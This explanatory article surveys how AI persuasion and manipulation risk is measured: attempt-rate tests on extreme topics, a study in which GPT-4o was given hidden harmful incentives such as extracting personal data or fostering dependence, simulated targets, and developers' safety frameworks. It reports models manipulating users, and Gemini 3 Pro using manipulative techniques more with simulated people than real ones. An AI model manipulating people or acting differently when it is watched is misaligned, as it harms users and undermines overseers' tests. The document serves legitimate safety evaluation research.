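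The judge was also much better at detecting a persuasion attempt than at rating its intensity. When the researchers told models to persuade with a particular intensity on a 100-point scale, the judge's estimates of that intensity were little better than chance. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a half-hearted argument for violence from a forceful one.

### Attempt rates in newer models

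*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. The table combines its results with those from 2025.

| Model | Year of test | Attempt rate on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 30–35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | Near zero |
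| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | 2026 | About 25% |

The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a company can nearly eliminate these attempts in a leading model. FAR.AI had disclosed its earlier results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports large reductions in models that the companies released or updated afterwards. The disclosure may have helped, though the companies could already have been working on the problem. However, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15–20% of the time.

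Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate fell by about 65 percentage points when it reasoned for longer, while the other two models stayed near zero at every setting. The original instructions told the models to persuade as if their lives depended on it. With that line and a mention of research removed, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of the harmful topics. Earlier versions of Gemini Pro had also varied widely, with no steady trend, so a result for one version does not reliably predict the result for the next.

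In all these tests, the model is told to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without that instruction. After the model was further trained on harmless examples of persuasion, the rate at which it tried to persuade rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims. Some of the published examples show the model arguing against a claim, so the 59% may include debunking. Even so, a company that trains a chatbot to sell gym memberships should check whether the chatbot has also become pushier on other subjects.

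### Willingness without skill, and skill without willingness

An attempt rate doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the argument. Google DeepMind's experiments with people suggested that manipulating more often doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive, and comparisons between companies' models suggest the same. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive on political subjects and Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.5 was also among the models least willing to argue for atrocities. A company can make a model that is very persuasive but usually refuses to use that ability for harm, although its refusals offer little protection from someone who can remove the safeguards.

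### Everyday questions with a hidden incentive

Researchers can measure success with real people if they make the subject milder. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for conversations about everyday problems. (Smith, Eslami and colleagues ran a different study with a similar title.)

Each participant chose a question from a list covering money, health, work, privacy and relationships. Someone who picked "Should I start investing?" first rated the statement that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. The participant then had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

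The researchers randomly varied the AI's hidden incentive. In some conversations the incentive was harmful, such as promoting a product, extracting personal data or making a lonely user dependent on the AI. In others the incentive was to help, or there was none. The researchers also varied whether the AI was given the participant's profile. At the end, they revealed the incentive and the purpose of the study.

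This design is closer than an open debate to the situation that worries people, because participants thought they were getting advice. They had also agreed to take part, unlike the people in the Zurich experiment.

Ratings moved by just under 16 points on average. This average doesn't measure the AI's persuasive effect, because it counts movement both towards and away from the AI's aim and includes people whose AI had no hidden aim. The typical change, taking direction into account, was close to zero.

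Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion, and they accept that manipulation could be stronger where more is at stake. They also measured beliefs only once after the conversation and didn't test whether anyone acted on them. The method can therefore show how an AI influences the opinions of someone who trusts it with an ordinary question, but not how much serious harm the AI could cause.

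### Predicting how far people will move

If AI models could predict people's reactions accurately, researchers could run the most dangerous conversations without human participants. Some companies have tried simulated targets. In two of OpenAI's tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. Researchers can learn something about a model's strategy from these tests, but the target model loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money.

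In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues directly tested how well four models anticipate people. They gave the models the transcript of each conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. In the table, a correlation of 0 would mean the predicted and real changes were unrelated, and 1 would be a perfect match. A positive bias means the predictions were too high on average.

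| Predicting model | Correlation with the real change | Average error in points | Average bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the models picked up a real pattern, but their errors were too large for it to be of much use in judging an individual. Ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for every participant would have given an average error of the same size. Only GPT-4o clearly did better, by about a point and a half.

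The small biases look more encouraging for researchers who need only an average across many people, although the sample mixed helpful, harmful and neutral conversations, so errors in one group could offset errors in another. Llama's predictions, for example, were noticeably worse when the AI had a harmful incentive, because they overestimated how far people would move. A team using Llama to screen for harmful persuasion would therefore have overestimated its effect.

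Information about the participants didn't reliably improve the models' predictions. When Shen and colleagues added demographic details and personality scores, DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42, but the other models' correlations hardly changed or got slightly worse. This is a bad sign for plans to study vulnerable people by telling a model to act like a lonely teenager. If real profiles add so little to predictions about ordinary adults, there is no good reason to trust an invented profile of someone researchers have never been able to test.

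The models also had the advantage of reading what the real participants had typed. In a full simulation, the simulated participant has to invent those replies as well. Akbulut and colleagues found that simulated replies can also change how the persuader behaves. In their tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones.

Automated detectors of manipulation did worse than the direct predictions. Shen and colleagues applied four published methods, which produced nine scores, and compared each score with how far people's ratings moved. Eight had essentially no relationship with the change in ratings. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of only 0.14. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what their designers built them to do.

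Better models may well predict people more accurately than these four, which are now old. Checking them is the harder problem. Researchers can compare a simulation with real people on investing or vaccines, but not on joining a terrorist group, because that would require the forbidden experiment. A simulation that proved accurate on every permitted subject would deserve more trust on the others, though researchers would still have to judge how much more.

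### Rating replies to old forum posts

OpenAI also tested AI persuasion using r/changemyview but, unlike the Zurich team, never posted its models' replies there. It collected existing posts and replies from the forum and had its models write new replies to the posts. Human raters then scored the AI's replies and the forum members' replies for persuasiveness. OpenAI described the test in its safety reports for models such as o1 and o3-mini, in 2024 and early 2025.

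OpenAI reported that its better models ranked around the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a rater would find a randomly chosen AI reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one roughly 80–90% of the time. It had set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance at the 95th percentile and concluded that its models had not reached it.

The method has ethical advantages, because nobody on the forum unknowingly talks to an AI and the raters know what they are taking part in. It is also cheap enough to repeat for every new model, with the same posts and the same kind of rater.

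But the raters weren't the people whose minds the replies were meant to change. Someone who already thinks zoos should close can give full marks to an argument against zoos without changing their mind, while the zoo lover who wrote the post might dismiss it. Raters may also reward a reply for being long, polite and well organised. And a percentile only ranks replies against each other, so it would be the same whether the best replies changed half the posters' minds or almost none.

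As Kowal and colleagues point out, tests that separate the writer from the reader also prevent the writer from tailoring an argument to the person. In a real conversation, the AI can find out which objection matters and answer it. Offline ratings could therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be over half an hour, even if they overestimate how persuasive its single replies are.

### Evidence from actual use

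Evidence from actual use avoids the artificial stakes and subjects of an experiment. A company can search its conversation logs for signs that a chatbot has manipulated people, such as false urgency or pressure to keep talking. It can also trace accounts that use its models for scams or political propaganda. Kowal and colleagues cite cases of fraud and mass spam, as well as government and company reports warning of terrorist recruitment and disinformation.

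This evidence is much better at showing what people try to do than whether they succeed. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that its models didn't seem to have meaningfully increased their audiences. The company graded the operations on a scale of how far a campaign spreads, from staying within a single community on one platform to provoking violence or a government response. Reach is a rough substitute for persuasion, because a post can spread widely among people who already agree with it, or reach only 50 people and convince several of them.

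It is hard to tell from conversation logs whether a chatbot changed its users' beliefs. If heavy users of a companion chatbot hold more conspiracy beliefs than other people, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who distrust their neighbours may prefer to talk to a machine. Random assignment would separate these explanations, but users choose their own chatbots and topics. The logs also rarely include a rating of the user's beliefs from before the conversation or a record of what the user did afterwards.

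A company could run a randomized test by releasing a safer version of its chatbot to a random half of its users first. If complaints or large impulsive purchases became less common in that half, the older version had probably contributed to them. This is less objectionable than deliberately adding manipulation, since nobody is worse off than before. But most users still wouldn't know they were in an experiment, and the company would temporarily withhold a protection from the other half.

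The most serious problem with incident reports and company logs is the cases they miss. A person who realises that a chatbot tricked them may complain, but someone it tricked completely has no reason to. Propagandists who run open models on their own computers don't appear in any company's logs. A low number of reported incidents could mean either that AI manipulation is rare or that the most successful kind is the hardest to notice.

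### What developers do with the evidence

Google DeepMind has the most detailed public threshold for manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. To reach the manipulation level, which the company added in September 2025, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and it must be reasonable to expect severe additional harm as a result. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

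Google DeepMind tests models against alert thresholds set below the critical level, so that it has time to react before a model reaches that level. A model that does reach the critical level needs safeguards, and a written argument that they are sufficient, before the public can use it. Google DeepMind also considers how often related misuse has happened. That is sensible for cyberattacks, since the victims usually know about them, but a lack of recorded incidents is much weaker reassurance about manipulation.

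Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. There is one for chemical and biological weapons but not yet for manipulation, which leaves no formal step for a model that can harm many individuals without causing a large-scale disaster. The EU's ban on manipulation covers roughly this kind of harm.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the earlier version 3 of the company's framework. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had a greater manipulative effect than materials without AI, but not significantly greater than earlier models, and that it didn't reach the alert thresholds. The company therefore considered the model's manipulation risk acceptable for release. The framework concentrates on harmful outcomes, so the model's willingness to argue for nearly anything in FAR.AI's test would not by itself have changed that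 result.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal and colleagues object that Google's test included too few people to support the comparison with earlier models. On one measure, the odds that a participant would change sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margin of error was very large. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of people changed sides with the old model, doubling the odds would mean about 46% did with the new one. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive as well as more willing to attempt persuasion.

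The critics are right that a non-significant result from a small test is weak evidence that nothing changed, but their own conclusion is uncertain for the same reason. Google DeepMind could be right about the threshold even if the critics are right about the trend, since a model can improve substantially and still be far from causing severe harm. The later study with 10,101 participants doesn't settle the dispute, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with information cards rather than an older model. The company was already running permitted experiments with people and could have recruited more participants for both models, so the ethics rules did not cause this gap.

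OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most severe risks, originally graded each model on several categories of risk, including persuasion, and the forum-reply test contributed to the persuasion grades. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. That puts more weight on evidence from actual use, which is available only after release.

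Other developers still test for harmful manipulation beforehand. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also treats harmful manipulation as a major risk. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must assess manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They may choose among several kinds of test, including benchmarks, simulations and studies with people, so they don't have to run a persuasion experiment. But Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which benchmarks and simulations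 don't observe.

### When an attempt is reason enough to act

Kowal and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't wait for proof that extreme persuasion works. Even a tiny success rate could be disastrous if the subject is terrorism, and AI has already changed people's minds on vaccines, elections and conspiracy theories. The results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that refusal is feasible. Hardly anyone has a good reason to want a chatbot to talk a stranger into torture, so refusal also barely affects legitimate users.

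A developer that finds its model producing arguments for child abuse should stop it from doing so, even if those arguments would persuade no one. An attempt-rate test, which measures how often a model tries to persuade, is enough to find the problem and check the fix.

The case against relying on indirect tests is stronger when a decision depends on the size of the danger. Changing someone's view of a tax policy is very different from getting them to kill, so success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A argues for violence in 90% of the conversations where someone tells it to, and convinces one person in 10,000 when it does. Model B argues for violence in only 2% of such conversations but convinces one person in 100. Over 100,000 of these conversations, A would convince nine people and B 20, even though B would look far safer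 on a test of how often each model attempts persuasion. If someone removed both models' safeguards so that they always complied, A would convince 10 people and B 1,000.

No indirect test can supply those success rates for violence, so a company can't use one to show that a model is harmless once someone has removed its safeguards. The company could instead assume that the model is as persuasive on forbidden subjects as on the permitted ones it has tested with real people. That assumption is probably much too pessimistic for murder and closer to the truth for a false story about a vaccine. It would be an acceptable basis for tighter security or closer monitoring, because these measures inconvenience few users.

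Indirect tests would be a poor basis for stopping a chatbot from arguing at all about vaccines, diets or taxes. People have good reasons to want persuasive help on such subjects, for example to give up smoking or to talk a relative out of a conspiracy theory. A developer should know how much harm the same ability does before taking that help away, and on these subjects it can find out by testing people who consent.
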